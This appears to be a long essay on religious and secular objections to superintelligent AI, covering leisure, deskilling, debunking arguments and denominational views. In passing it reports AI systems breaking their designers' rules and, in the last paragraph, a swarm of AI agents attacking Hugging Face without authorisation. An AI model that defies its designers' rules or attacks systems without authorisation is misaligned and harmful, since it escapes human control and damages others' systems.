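| An obstacle to outgrow | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit | Free us for higher things |

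The fear of leisure follows from the view that work is a punishment. It also follows from the view that work is a calling, but only if the calling has to be a job. It doesn't follow from Teilhard's view. Checketts places himself between the calling view and Teilhard's. He thinks Christians can accept the end of drudgery because they will still have sick people to look after, prisoners to visit and prayers to say.

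A superintelligence might nurse the sick better than we do, a possibility Checketts doesn't discuss. Visiting a prisoner is different, because part of what the prisoner wants is for a human being to have made the effort to come.

### What happens to people without work

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village a year or two later, when about three quarters of its 478 families had no one working. They collected household budgets, school essays and diaries of how people spent the day, and timed villagers walking down the main street.

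They found almost exactly what a pessimist would predict. The villagers had plenty of time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though the library had stopped charging. The men walked slowly, stopped often, and could hardly say afterwards what they had done all morning. The women walked faster, because they still had meals to cook and clothes to mend, on much less money.

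The villagers were also very poor, so some of what looks like the effect of idleness must be the effect of hunger and worry. The researchers sorted families by mood, and the income of those they called unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, compared with 19 for the apathetic ones.

Later research shows that poverty isn't the whole explanation. In 2009 Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, against 16 per cent of people with jobs. Distress tended to rise when people lost work and fall when they found it, so the difference isn't only due to unhappy people losing their jobs.

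Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in a trial with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where there was very little to do. They gave some a simple paid job, gave others the same amount of money without work, and compared both with a group that got neither. The job improved people's wellbeing much more than the money did. Two thirds of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. This is about the best evidence there is that work does people good apart from the wages, though a refugee camp lacks nearly everything else that might have had the same effect.

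All of these people were out of work against their will. Retirement is closer to what a rich society run by machines might offer, and the findings on it are much more mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent just after they turn 62, when many claim their state pension and stop working. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared countries with different pension ages and concluded that early retirement damages memory. But Norma Coe and colleagues (2012), who used early-retirement offers from American employers, found no clear effect on office workers' thinking and, if anything, a benefit for manual workers.

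Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days changed very little, since they had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction hardly changed among people who retired from jobs. The obvious explanation is that once the unemployed became pensioners, they and their neighbours stopped seeing their lack of a job as a failure. If so, much of the misery of unemployment comes from a norm that people of working age ought to work, and a society in which nobody worked might drop that norm.

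Trials that give people money test whether they stop working when they can afford to. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported on a thousand Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less each week than a group that got $50 a month, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. Researchers in Sweden followed lottery winners for more than a decade and found that winners of large prizes stayed more satisfied with their lives than winners of small ones. Secure money evidently doesn't ruin people, but most of these people kept their jobs, and all of them lived among neighbours who worked.

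The evidence therefore supports the claim that work gives people much besides wages, and that losing it against one's will does harm. It gives much less support to the claim that nothing else could replace work. Jahoda later listed what a job provides without anyone intending it: a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, a position in society and something to do. A monastery provides all of these, but it also imposes a strict schedule, a superior and rules, which most people don't have in mind when they imagine a life of leisure.

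Who owns the machines may matter as much as what people do all day. The same superintelligence could give millions of people the security of pensioners or leave them in mass unemployment like Marienthal's, on a much larger scale. DeLashmutt expects something closer to Marienthal unless the economy changes, because "the promise of leisure has been captured by profit."

### Skills that fade

The claim about skill is easier to test, because people have already begun handing tasks to AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After they had got used to it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The researchers didn't assign doctors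 or patients at random, so something else might have caused the drop, but if AI did, it took only months.

Two randomised experiments tested how AI affects people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students with no AI, then 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. Among those with AI, people who asked it for explanations did better than people who had it write the code.

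The objectors are right that people lose skills, or never learn them, when a machine does the work. How much this matters depends on the skill. Few people think we declined when most of us forgot how to shoe horses. But the doctors' loss of skill would matter a great deal if the Polish clinics had to go a week without their AI, and relying on a tool that may fail is misplaced trust whatever one believes about God. If the AI never fails, the patients are better off, and only the doctors will miss the skills they lost.

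Aristotle wanted children to play music because of what playing did to them. By that reasoning, a skill can be worth having even when nobody needs what it produces. The Turkish experiment fits this view fairly well, since a small change in the software determined whether the students learned. In a world of leisure, people could use the version that gives hints, but they might not if they had no exam to take.

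### Keynes's grandchildren

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would need to work perhaps 15 hours a week. He thought no country could look forward to this age of leisure "without a dread", because we had evolved to struggle for a living, and he suggested that people would have to share out the remaining work to stay contented. Keynes was not religious, so this fear doesn't depend on believing Genesis.

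Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen by about as much as Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen less than he expected. His error about hours is smaller than people sometimes suggest. Sutton points out that the average American married couple spends almost as many hours in paid work as in the 1880s, but that figure combines husbands, who now work fewer hours, with wives, who work many more for pay. Germans now average roughly 1,340 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, while Keynes's 15-hour week would come to fewer than 800.

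Economists have several explanations. When wages rise, an hour off costs more in lost pay, so people may take fewer of them. Many people enjoy their jobs, or like how their jobs reflect on them. Keynes himself distinguished needs we feel regardless of what others have from the need to be ahead of them, and noted that the second kind may have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated it. Household machines also helped less than one might expect. Sutton cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that washing machines and dishwashers raised the standard of cleanliness that families expected.

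Past predictions of mass leisure were wrong, but that doesn't show that the fear of leisure is needless. They failed mainly because machines made an hour of human work more valuable. A man with a digger, for example, earns more than a man with a spade. This reason no longer holds if a machine can run the digger, the office and the company better and more cheaply than any person. Taking an hour off would then cost a person almost nothing in lost pay.

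People could be worse than a superintelligence at everything and still have work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her own hours are scarce. But engineers could copy a superintelligence, so its hours would be scarce only while chips or electricity were. People might still find some work, but no employer would pay them more than it would cost to have the machine do it, and that could be too little to live on.

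The wish to be ahead of others doesn't depend on wages and would presumably survive without them. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still join clubs, study openings and care a lot about losing to each other. This is the best evidence so far that people will keep working at something a machine does better. But very few of them play because they have to, and hardly any would say chess had taken the place of a job.

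## How to tell a commitment from a fear

Keynes's dread of an age of leisure did not depend on theology, and Turing suspected that the popularity of the argument from the soul also came from dread. Before asking whether such a suspicion is true of anyone, we should ask what it would prove if it were.

### When the origin of a belief matters

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (APA Blog, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized the Nazi precedent. That was the genetic fallacy, because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, whoever acted on it first.

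The fact that a belief comes from wishful thinking is especially weak evidence about whether it is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, compares wishful thinking to a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. If wishes reliably produced false beliefs, we could learn a lot by believing the opposite, but they don't. So if a man denies that machines can think only because he hates the idea, his denial isn't evidence that they can or that they can't.

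It may still tell us that he has no good reason for his belief. An argument to that effect is a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its structure, which in plain words is:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth. (Kahane calls such causes "off track".)
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

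Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin is in this position, and so is a mother who would admire whatever her son did. The argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it doesn't conclude that the belief is false.

The first premise is hard to establish because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. The premise holds only if the off-track cause leaves no room for evidence or argument. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease prompted those ideas, Marx might then have found good reasons for them and kept believing them for those reasons. Similarly, a monk horrified by thinking machines might look for a proof that they are impossible and find a sound one, though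 he might also accept a bad one because he likes its conclusion.

Boudry thinks philosophers are too quick to call it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origin. Few of our beliefs come with a proof, he says, and without independent evidence, a belief's origin is very informative. People at a séance feel the cup on a Ouija board moving by itself, but psychologists have found that the sitters push it with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. Hardly anyone would call it a fallacy to count this against the idea that ghosts move the cup. Boudry applies the same reasoning to belief in God, though a theist will deny that independent evidence is missing there.

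Klement adds that origins matter when someone offers the existence of a belief as evidence for it. Suppose a woman argues that there is more to a mind than mechanism because nearly everyone feels that there is, and so many people would be unlikely to feel this if it were false. It is fair to reply that people feel it because they like to be special. The reply doesn't show that minds are mechanisms, but it weakens her reason for thinking they aren't. Turing's remark about our wish to be superior would be a good answer to her argument, but it doesn't address Ross's argument about addition.

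### Freud and Plantinga

Sigmund Freud accused religion of wishful thinking in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He calls a belief an illusion "when wish-fulfilment is a prominent factor in its motivation", whether or not it is true. He counts Aristotle's belief that vermin come from dung as an error but not an illusion, presumably because nobody wanted it to be true. Columbus had an illusion when he thought he had found a new sea route to India. A girl may have the illusion that a prince will come and marry her, and Freud notes that this has occasionally happened.

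Freud thought nobody could prove or refute most religious doctrines, but he found it "very odd that this is all just as we should wish it ourselves". He called a belief an illusion if it was motivated in large part by a wish, whether or not it was true. By that definition, the belief that no machine can think might be an illusion, and so might the belief that machines will abolish death.

The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered Freud in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). In the section *The F&M Complaint Revisited* (F and M are Freud and Marx), he does not accuse Freud of the genetic fallacy. If a machine picks sentences at random, he says, you commit no fallacy by declining to believe one of them, because you have no reason to think it true. He takes Freud to be saying that belief in God lacks warrant, which is roughly what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. On Plantinga's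 account, a belief has warrant only if it comes from mental faculties that are working properly and aimed at truth.

Freud would then have to show that wishes produce belief in God, and also that these wishes are not aimed at truth. Plantinga doubts he can do either. Christianity teaches people that they are sinners who deserve damnation, which few people want to be true, and many people dislike the idea of a being who knows their every thought. Even if a wish does produce the belief, it might still lead us to the truth, because God might have given us a longing for him so that we would come to know him, as Augustine thought.

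Belief in God may well have warrant if he exists, and probably has none if he doesn't. In *The de Jure Question is not Independent of the de Facto Question*, another section of the book, Plantinga concludes that a critic cannot call the belief irrational while claiming not to know whether it is true. The critic would first have to show that it is false.

Gregory Dawes and Jonathan Jong disagree with Plantinga. In a passage that the blogger exapologist (2014) reproduces in *Dawes and Jong on Defeating Christians*, they say a critic could offer a more plausible account of what causes Christian belief and show that this cause is unreliable. Plantinga could reply that which account seems plausible depends on whether you already believe in God. That is true of some accounts, but a process that led people in different countries to believe in incompatible gods would look unreliable even to someone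 who was sure one of them existed.

Plantinga's reply partly protects the belief that God made us in his image. It protects forecasts about machines much less, because few theologians would say that God gave us a special faculty for knowing what computers will be able to do. An author who starts from the image of God and concludes that AI will never have common sense needs an argument connecting the two. If that argument is bad, the belief doesn't support the conclusion, even if God revealed that belief.

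### What an author's word is worth

An author can persuade you with an argument, or just by being someone whose opinion you respect. Suspicions about an author's motives mainly affect the second kind of persuasion, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that machines cannot reason, then reads a well-known author's claim that they cannot. How much this should change her estimate depends on how likely the author was to write the claim if it was true and if it was false. A committed author might have written it with probability 0.95 if it was true and 0.90 if it was false, and a more responsive one with probability 0.8 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false.

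Suppose there are 100 worlds in which machines cannot reason and 100 in which they can. The committed author writes the sentence in 95 of the worlds where it is true and 90 of those where it is false. It is true in 95 of those 185 worlds, so the reader's confidence that machines cannot reason should rise from 50 per cent to about 51. The responsive author writes it in 80 worlds where it is true and 20 where it is false, so the reader's confidence should rise to 80 per cent.

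| The author writes | Probability if machines cannot reason | Probability if they can | Reader's confidence that they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed: "They cannot" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Responsive: "They cannot" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Committed: "They can" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |

In the last row, the committed author unexpectedly writes that machines *can* reason. This should move the reader much further than the author's usual opinion does, to 67 per cent confidence that they can.

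Additional committed authors would raise a reader's confidence only slowly. Ten who had made up their minds independently would bring it to about 63 per cent, but ten who had all learned the view from the same textbook might raise it barely more than one would. In the extreme case, an opinion carries no information. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train their models to deny being conscious whether or not they are. If a model would deny it either way, the denial should not change the reader's confidence.

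None of this affects an argument that you can check yourself. Boudry's example is the proof that there is no largest prime number. Once you have the proof in front of you, it doesn't matter whether your teacher was a Nazi or whether you have bet money on the result. Likewise, if the committed author sets out Ross's argument that no physical process is determinate, you can examine its premises, and the figure of 0.90 doesn't affect whether they are true.

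The distinction is less clear when a reader can't follow the argument. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that we can't do a chess computer's search ourselves, so we trust its move because we know how the program searches. Someone untrained in logic who reads Lucas on Gödel must likewise rely partly on Lucas. A commenter on Boudry's essay raised the problem that if clever people could argue equally well for either side, but all wanted the same conclusion, then many good arguments for it would be very weak evidence that it is true. The remedy is to look for the best arguments on the other side.

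### Four questions to ask about a text

Nobody can look up a figure like 0.90, because nobody can watch the same author in a world where the facts are different. But what an author has published gives some idea of it. Four questions are useful:

1. Does the author say what would change their mind?
2. Does the limit they set for machines move each time a machine passes it?
3. Do they apply the same standard to human beings?
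4. Do they concede points that hurt their own case?

An author who names a result that would prove them wrong takes a risk that a partisan would avoid. But they may not accept that result when it arrives. Marks, for example, asked for a harder test in 2026 than the one he had proposed in 2022. An author can also have a good reason not to name such a result. No experiment would persuade a mathematician that there is a largest prime, and no calculator's performance could refute Ross, who already grants that it gets all the right answers. It is fairer to ask Ross which premise a critic would have to overturn. He makes clear that his argument fails if even one physical process is determinate.

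When a machine does what an author said no machine could do, the author can admit the mistake, deny that the machine really did it, or say that the ability was never what mattered. An author who admits the mistake and sets a more careful limit is learning from it. Someone who sets a new limit every time, and never explains what was wrong with the last one, probably has some other reason for believing that machines have a limit. That reason might be good, and the newest limit might be correct. The pattern also has to appear in one person's claims. If one critic said that machines would never play good chess and another said they would never write poetry, neither of them changed their limit when the chess prediction failed. Enthusiasts do something similar with dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a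 man can do, and others have been pushing back the date ever since.

Double standards are common and easy to miss. If a chatbot's silly mistake shows that it understands nothing, a professor's silly mistake ought to show the same about the professor. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that readers who thought AI could not think tended to overrate the logic of texts written by humans. But some double standards are justified. A child and a recording can both say "I'm hungry", and we are right to feed only the child, because we know how recordings work. Thomists think they have a similar reason for treating people and computers differently. So an author who applies a double standard needs an argument for it, and may have one.

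Concessions matter because of this arithmetic. A committed author who says something awkward for his own side is more informative than one who repeats its usual position. The Vatican gained some credibility when it called AI's future capabilities unpredictable, since a flat denial would have suited its argument better. Still, a concession doesn't make the rest of the text true. Klement imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign contributions. We might admire her courage, but we can't infer that her position is correct. A shrewd author might also concede a small point to gain trust on a large one. And it can be hard to tell what is in someone's interest. An AI executive who says his product could destroy the world seems to be speaking against his interest, but he is also telling investors how powerful it is.

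### Pocket calculators

Bad answers to all four questions would suggest that something other than evidence was sustaining a belief, but would not show whether that was a commitment or a fear. To tell which, it helps to ask what the author says about machines that frighten nobody.

A commitment about minds applies to every machine, even harmless ones, whereas a fear should grow with the threat. Ross's argument implies that a pocket calculator doesn't add. Hardly anyone is afraid of pocket calculators, so fear is a poor explanation of his view. If he had been arguing out of fear, we might expect him to accept that calculators add and to object only when software began writing philosophy papers.

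Dates also help to distinguish a commitment from a fear. Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that the intellect is immaterial, so fear of AI can't explain why he believed it, though it might explain why someone cites him now. For example, a translator might start reading Aquinas the same week she loses her job to a chatbot.

Freud would say that an older fear, of death and of our own helplessness, lies behind the doctrine. He may be right, but his charge applies to religion in general, and whether Plantinga's reply to it succeeds doesn't depend on what computers can do.

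### The hopes of AI's promoters

People who expect machines to think have commitments of their own. The American biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1997 that he and other scientists had "a prior commitment, a commitment to materialism". The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, admitted the same year, "I hope there is no God!" He guessed that such feelings were common and were responsible for much of the reductionism of the time. Someone who wants there to be no souls has a motive for expecting that a machine can think without one.

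Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, thinks some of AI's promoters also have religious hopes. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt out of place in a world where good people suffer. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where people would live for ever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil are frustrated by human bodies, which learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect technology to produce a new world of machine intelligence, where people will live for ever as software after copying their minds into computers. They also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

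Nearly all these authors reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says the pattern is like early Christianity, except that the authors "slide out God" and put laws of science in his place.

The hope of escaping death by uploading the mind fits Freud's definition of an illusion about as well as anything in the Bible does. But rejecting the whole forecast for that reason would be the genetic fallacy. According to Geraci, most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away at the earliest. On present evidence, the people with apocalyptic hopes were closer to the truth about machine intelligence than those contributors were. Their forecast of mind uploading, the part they had most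 reason to wish for, has had no comparable success.

Kurzweil makes clear what would change his mind, because he dates his predictions. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. But he also explains his critics away. According to Geraci, he thinks they doubt the singularity because they see history as linear when progress is really exponential. Like Freud's, this debunking argument works only if the person making it is right about the point in dispute.

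Geraci may overstate how much the promoters owe to the Bible. People wanted to escape death long before anyone wrote the Book of Revelation, and Moravec could have wanted the same simply because he is mortal. The contrast with Japan is better evidence of religious influence. Geraci argues that Shinto and Buddhist ideas, which allow a made object to be sacred, have helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life. If he is right, religious background shapes what people want from robots. He says the religious themes in Moravec's and Kurzweil's work deserve public debate whether or not their predictions are accurate, and he isn't trying to refute them.

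Ordinary users can also have motives for their beliefs. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), comfort, companionship or money may lead people to keep believing that a chatbot is conscious despite the evidence. The paper adds that people can usually keep a belief they want only if they can justify it to themselves, so wildly implausible beliefs tend not to last. If so, the same is presumably true of people who loathe chatbots.

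### Fear that follows the evidence

Hope for AI and fear of it often occur in the same places. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley where some people expect AI to overcome death and others expect it to end civilisation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reports Beth Singler's view that anxiety is at the root of both. She may be right, but anxiety doesn't always distort judgement.

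Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast. If she is so frightened that she decides it must be nothing and avoids the doctor, her fear has determined what she believes. Plantinga has this kind of case in mind in *How Shall We Understand the F&M Complaint?* when he includes fear among the emotions that can override reason. If instead she believes the lump might be cancer because she knows that some lumps are, and is frightened as a result, her belief has caused her fear and there is nothing irrational about it.

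The two women might feel the same, but they would respond differently to new evidence. After a clear scan, a fear that responds to evidence should shrink, though perhaps not immediately. A woman who is still certain that she has cancer after three clear scans has a fear that no longer depends on the evidence. Fear can therefore bias people towards believing in a danger as well as towards denying it. The people Turing described as having their heads in the sand were like the woman who avoids the doctor. Someone who would remain certain that AI will kill us, whatever safety researchers discovered, would be like the woman with three clear scans.

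Moore's stated fear of uncontrollable machines looks like the kind that responds to evidence. If he was uneasy about technology before he read about superintelligence, that doesn't count against him. The unease may only have made him pay attention, as the woman's fear might send her to the doctor.

Pope Leo ends his criticism of transhumanism, in paragraph 129 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, by writing that the real alternative is "not between enthusiasm and fear". This is very weak evidence that he isn't afraid, since he might well have written the same thing if he were. But readers can test this by asking whether what he says about jobs and weapons would change if the facts changed.

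## Where believers disagree, and where secular critics agree with them

We can't test whether Pope Leo would have written *Magnifica Humanitas* if he didn't believe in the soul, but we can compare people whose beliefs already differ. If objections to superintelligent AI come from doctrine, people with different doctrines should object to different things. If they come from fear, they should grow when the news gets worse and be loudest among those with the most to lose. If they come from arguments, people who reject the doctrine should often reach the same conclusions.

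The test is rough, because alarming news can also be good evidence. A pastor who starts preaching about AI after a serious accident may be frightened, persuaded or both.

### One Bible, several answers

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, objects to superintelligence for two different reasons. He argues first that wisdom and moral reasoning are qualities of the soul and that an algorithm "cannot possess the breath of life", so we must make sure machines serve us. He also argues that it is morally unacceptable to build systems nobody can control, so superintelligence should wait for a scientific consensus that it is safe and for clear public consent.

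The argument about control doesn't depend on the argument about souls. Most people would object to being ruled by a foreign army, even though its soldiers have souls.

One reader commented under the essay that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows what souls *do*, so we can't infer what a machine will be unable to do from its lack of one. This is right, but Benanti mostly avoids the mistake. He allows that engineers might reach "the functional benchmarks" of AGI, and says only that an algorithm probably couldn't produce subjective experience. He doesn't qualify his claim about the breath of life in the same way.

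The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, draw something different from the same verses of Genesis. In 2019 their ethics commission (ERLC) led a statement of principles in twelve articles. One of its officers told Christianity Today (2019) that Christians needed "a common starting point" for judging the technology. The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, accepts that these tools will "even surpass human ability in particular ways" and nowhere denies that a machine could think. Its account of human worth doesn't depend on whether machines can think, because it bases that worth on a status God has granted and criticises society for basing it on capacities. *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, lists reasoning among the tasks that AI now routinely performs.

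The guide may mean only that AI gets the same results as reasoning. Still, if people denied that machines think because they believe in the image of God, Baptists should deny it as firmly as the Vatican does. The difference seems to come from Aquinas's theory of the intellect, which the Vatican accepts and Baptists have never adopted.

The resolution also states that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". Anyone who believes this has no reason to fear that AI will dethrone God, though they could still fear what it will do to people. The Baptists say they want to avoid "fearful rejection". Their saying so is weak evidence that they aren't afraid, but their doctrine does give them a reason to be calm.

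Vinay Samuel, an Indian theologian who helped found the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, is an evangelical, as Southern Baptists are, but an atheist could make his argument about AI. On 16 October 2026 he told a webinar that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, his reason is that AI is an information-processing machine. This leaves room for a machine that is conscious in some other way, and for one far more capable than we are.

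Samuel thinks God always meant people to make tools, but he fears that our tools could become our masters. He also compared reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules with the Bible's account of human disobedience. The comparison is awkward for him because Adam understood an order and chose to ignore it, which is hard to do without being conscious. Vijayesh Lal, who leads the Evangelical Fellowship of India, makes a similar comparison that avoids this problem. In Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised*, he says we are making AI in our own image, so its faults are largely our own. An engineer would say much the same about a system that learned from human writing.

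Other Christian theologians have accepted that a machine could bear the image of God. Anne Foerst, who worked with the MIT team that built the humanoid robot Cog, argued in 1998 that the image of God is a task God has given us and doesn't set us apart from animals or machines. A sufficiently intelligent robot could then take on the same task. She thought building one might cure us of the pretension that we are different in kind from everything else. Karen O'Donnell has similarly argued that an advanced AI might have a real claim to bear God's image. Jordan Wales disagrees because he thinks a person must have an inner life, and he sees none in current AI.

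We can predict what Christians think a machine could be much better from their view of what the soul or the image of God consists of than from their being Christian. But even that view may have limited influence in practice. Laura Ammon and Randall Reed compared the Church's sixteenth-century debates about Native Americans with recent ones about gay Christians, and concluded that theological arguments had played a surprisingly small part in deciding who could belong. They expect the same with robots. If they are right, congregations will accept or reject machines for social reasons and adjust their theology afterwards.

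### Other accounts of the mind

Orthodox Christianity has no central authority that speaks for all its churches, so its views on AI come mostly from individual theologians. Dorobantu, who draws on Stăniloae's idea of a human priesthood, doesn't claim that a machine could never be a self, but he doubts that we would recognise it as a person. A conscious AI might have different senses, complete access to its own memory, and a sense of time thousands of times slower than ours, so it might think in categories we can't imagine.

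Jewish and Muslim writers have tended to ask who can be held responsible. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026), by Md Zahidul Islam, a computer scientist in Australia, summarises both traditions. In Jewish ethics, a moral agent needs intention, free choice and duties under God's covenant. In Islamic theology, responsibility (*taklīf*) belongs to a being with a soul and a will that must answer to God. On either account, a computer can't be guilty of anything. But something can be dangerous without being guilty, as a landslide is, so neither account limits how clever or dangerous a computer could be.

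Qur'an 17:85 says that the spirit is God's concern and that people have been given little knowledge of it, which might even discourage a confident denial that a machine has a soul. Muslim authorities have said much less about superintelligence than the Vatican has. In 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed document that calls for transparency, fairness and privacy. Leaders of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima the following year. Its principles would apply equally to software that rejects loan applications and to a superintelligence.

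Buddhism is a better test of whether the belief that machines can't have minds comes only from the Christian doctrine of the soul. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent soul, and believe that people can be reborn as animals. Yet according to the University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026), the Dalai Lama believes that the human mind has something unique which no technology will fully replicate.

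Another doctrine would explain the Dalai Lama's current view that engineers cannot replicate a mind. Tibetan Buddhists hold that each moment of consciousness arises from an earlier one, so matter alone can never produce consciousness. The same doctrine allows a mind to move into a new body. In conversations with scientists in 1987, later published as *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama said he couldn't rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. This fits his current view because the engineers would have housed an existing mind rather than replicated one. Turing said something very close to this when he wrote about machines as mansions for souls.

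Japanese Buddhists have gone further. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Bungen Oi, a priest at a temple near Tokyo, has held funerals for Sony's robot dogs because he believes everything has a bit of soul. This belief also fits Shinto, in which a tree or a rock can be sacred. For people who think this way, a thinking machine would not break any rule about what can have a soul, but it could still be dangerous.

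Some Hindus in Nepal look forward to superintelligent AI. AI and Faith summarises work by Robert Geraci and Stephen Kaplan on the belief that in the present dark age, the Kali Yuga, people perform rituals badly but robots might perform them perfectly. Some Nepalis imagine that Kalki, the final incarnation of the god Vishnu and renewer of the world, could be an artificial being.

Views about what a machine *is* therefore follow doctrine fairly closely, provided we compare particular doctrines rather than whole religions. This result is tentative because it rests on a handful of people who happened to write or speak about AI, and because Nepal and Rome differ in more than theology.

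### Who signed

Views about what to do don't divide along the same lines. Hardin names three religious leaders among the notable signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*: Benanti, Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States. He doesn't name the Dalai Lama, Samuel or any Southern Baptist leader. Others may be further down the list, since the statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

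All three treat superintelligence as something companies might build. Kim says he wants AI used to relieve suffering, and warns against a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Jones, in his article for Seventh-day Adventists, takes seriously that some companies aim to build a system more capable than all of humanity combined.

Neither Moore nor Kim mentions the soul in their published reasons. The atheist actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, objects to "a power that we could neither understand nor control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another secular signatory, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", as does Moore.

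The religious and secular signatories didn't reach their conclusion separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks that the objection rests on an argument rather than a doctrine. In the spring of 2025, the evangelical leaders Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump about AI. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes their sentence opposing "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Moore repeated it almost word for word when he signed the Statement. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, carries the letter on one of its websites. It also supports a programme to teach pastors and imams about the risks of AI, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced eight days after the Statement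 came out. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds the publisher of Transformer, the site that ran Benanti's essay.

There is nothing wrong with campaigners recruiting allies, but it makes the clergy's signatures weaker evidence of the danger than if the clergy had worked it out on their own. It also weakens the suspicion that their theology produced the fear, since they seem to have got much of it from AI researchers.

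Their religion shows more in what they add. In *Christianity in the Age of AI*, their letter to Trump, Moore and Rodriguez write that "virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary". That is hard to reconcile with Aquinas, who ranked contemplation above action. The day after the Statement's release, Moore and Kim were in Rome to sign a declaration with Jewish leaders, including the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman. According to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the declaration asks for AI to preserve human dignity, prevent harm and stay under human control. People who are neither Christian nor Jewish can want these things too.

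### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without authorisation. In early September a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI race to slow down. Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers in Britain for their views on these events in *AI takeover*, published on 15 September.

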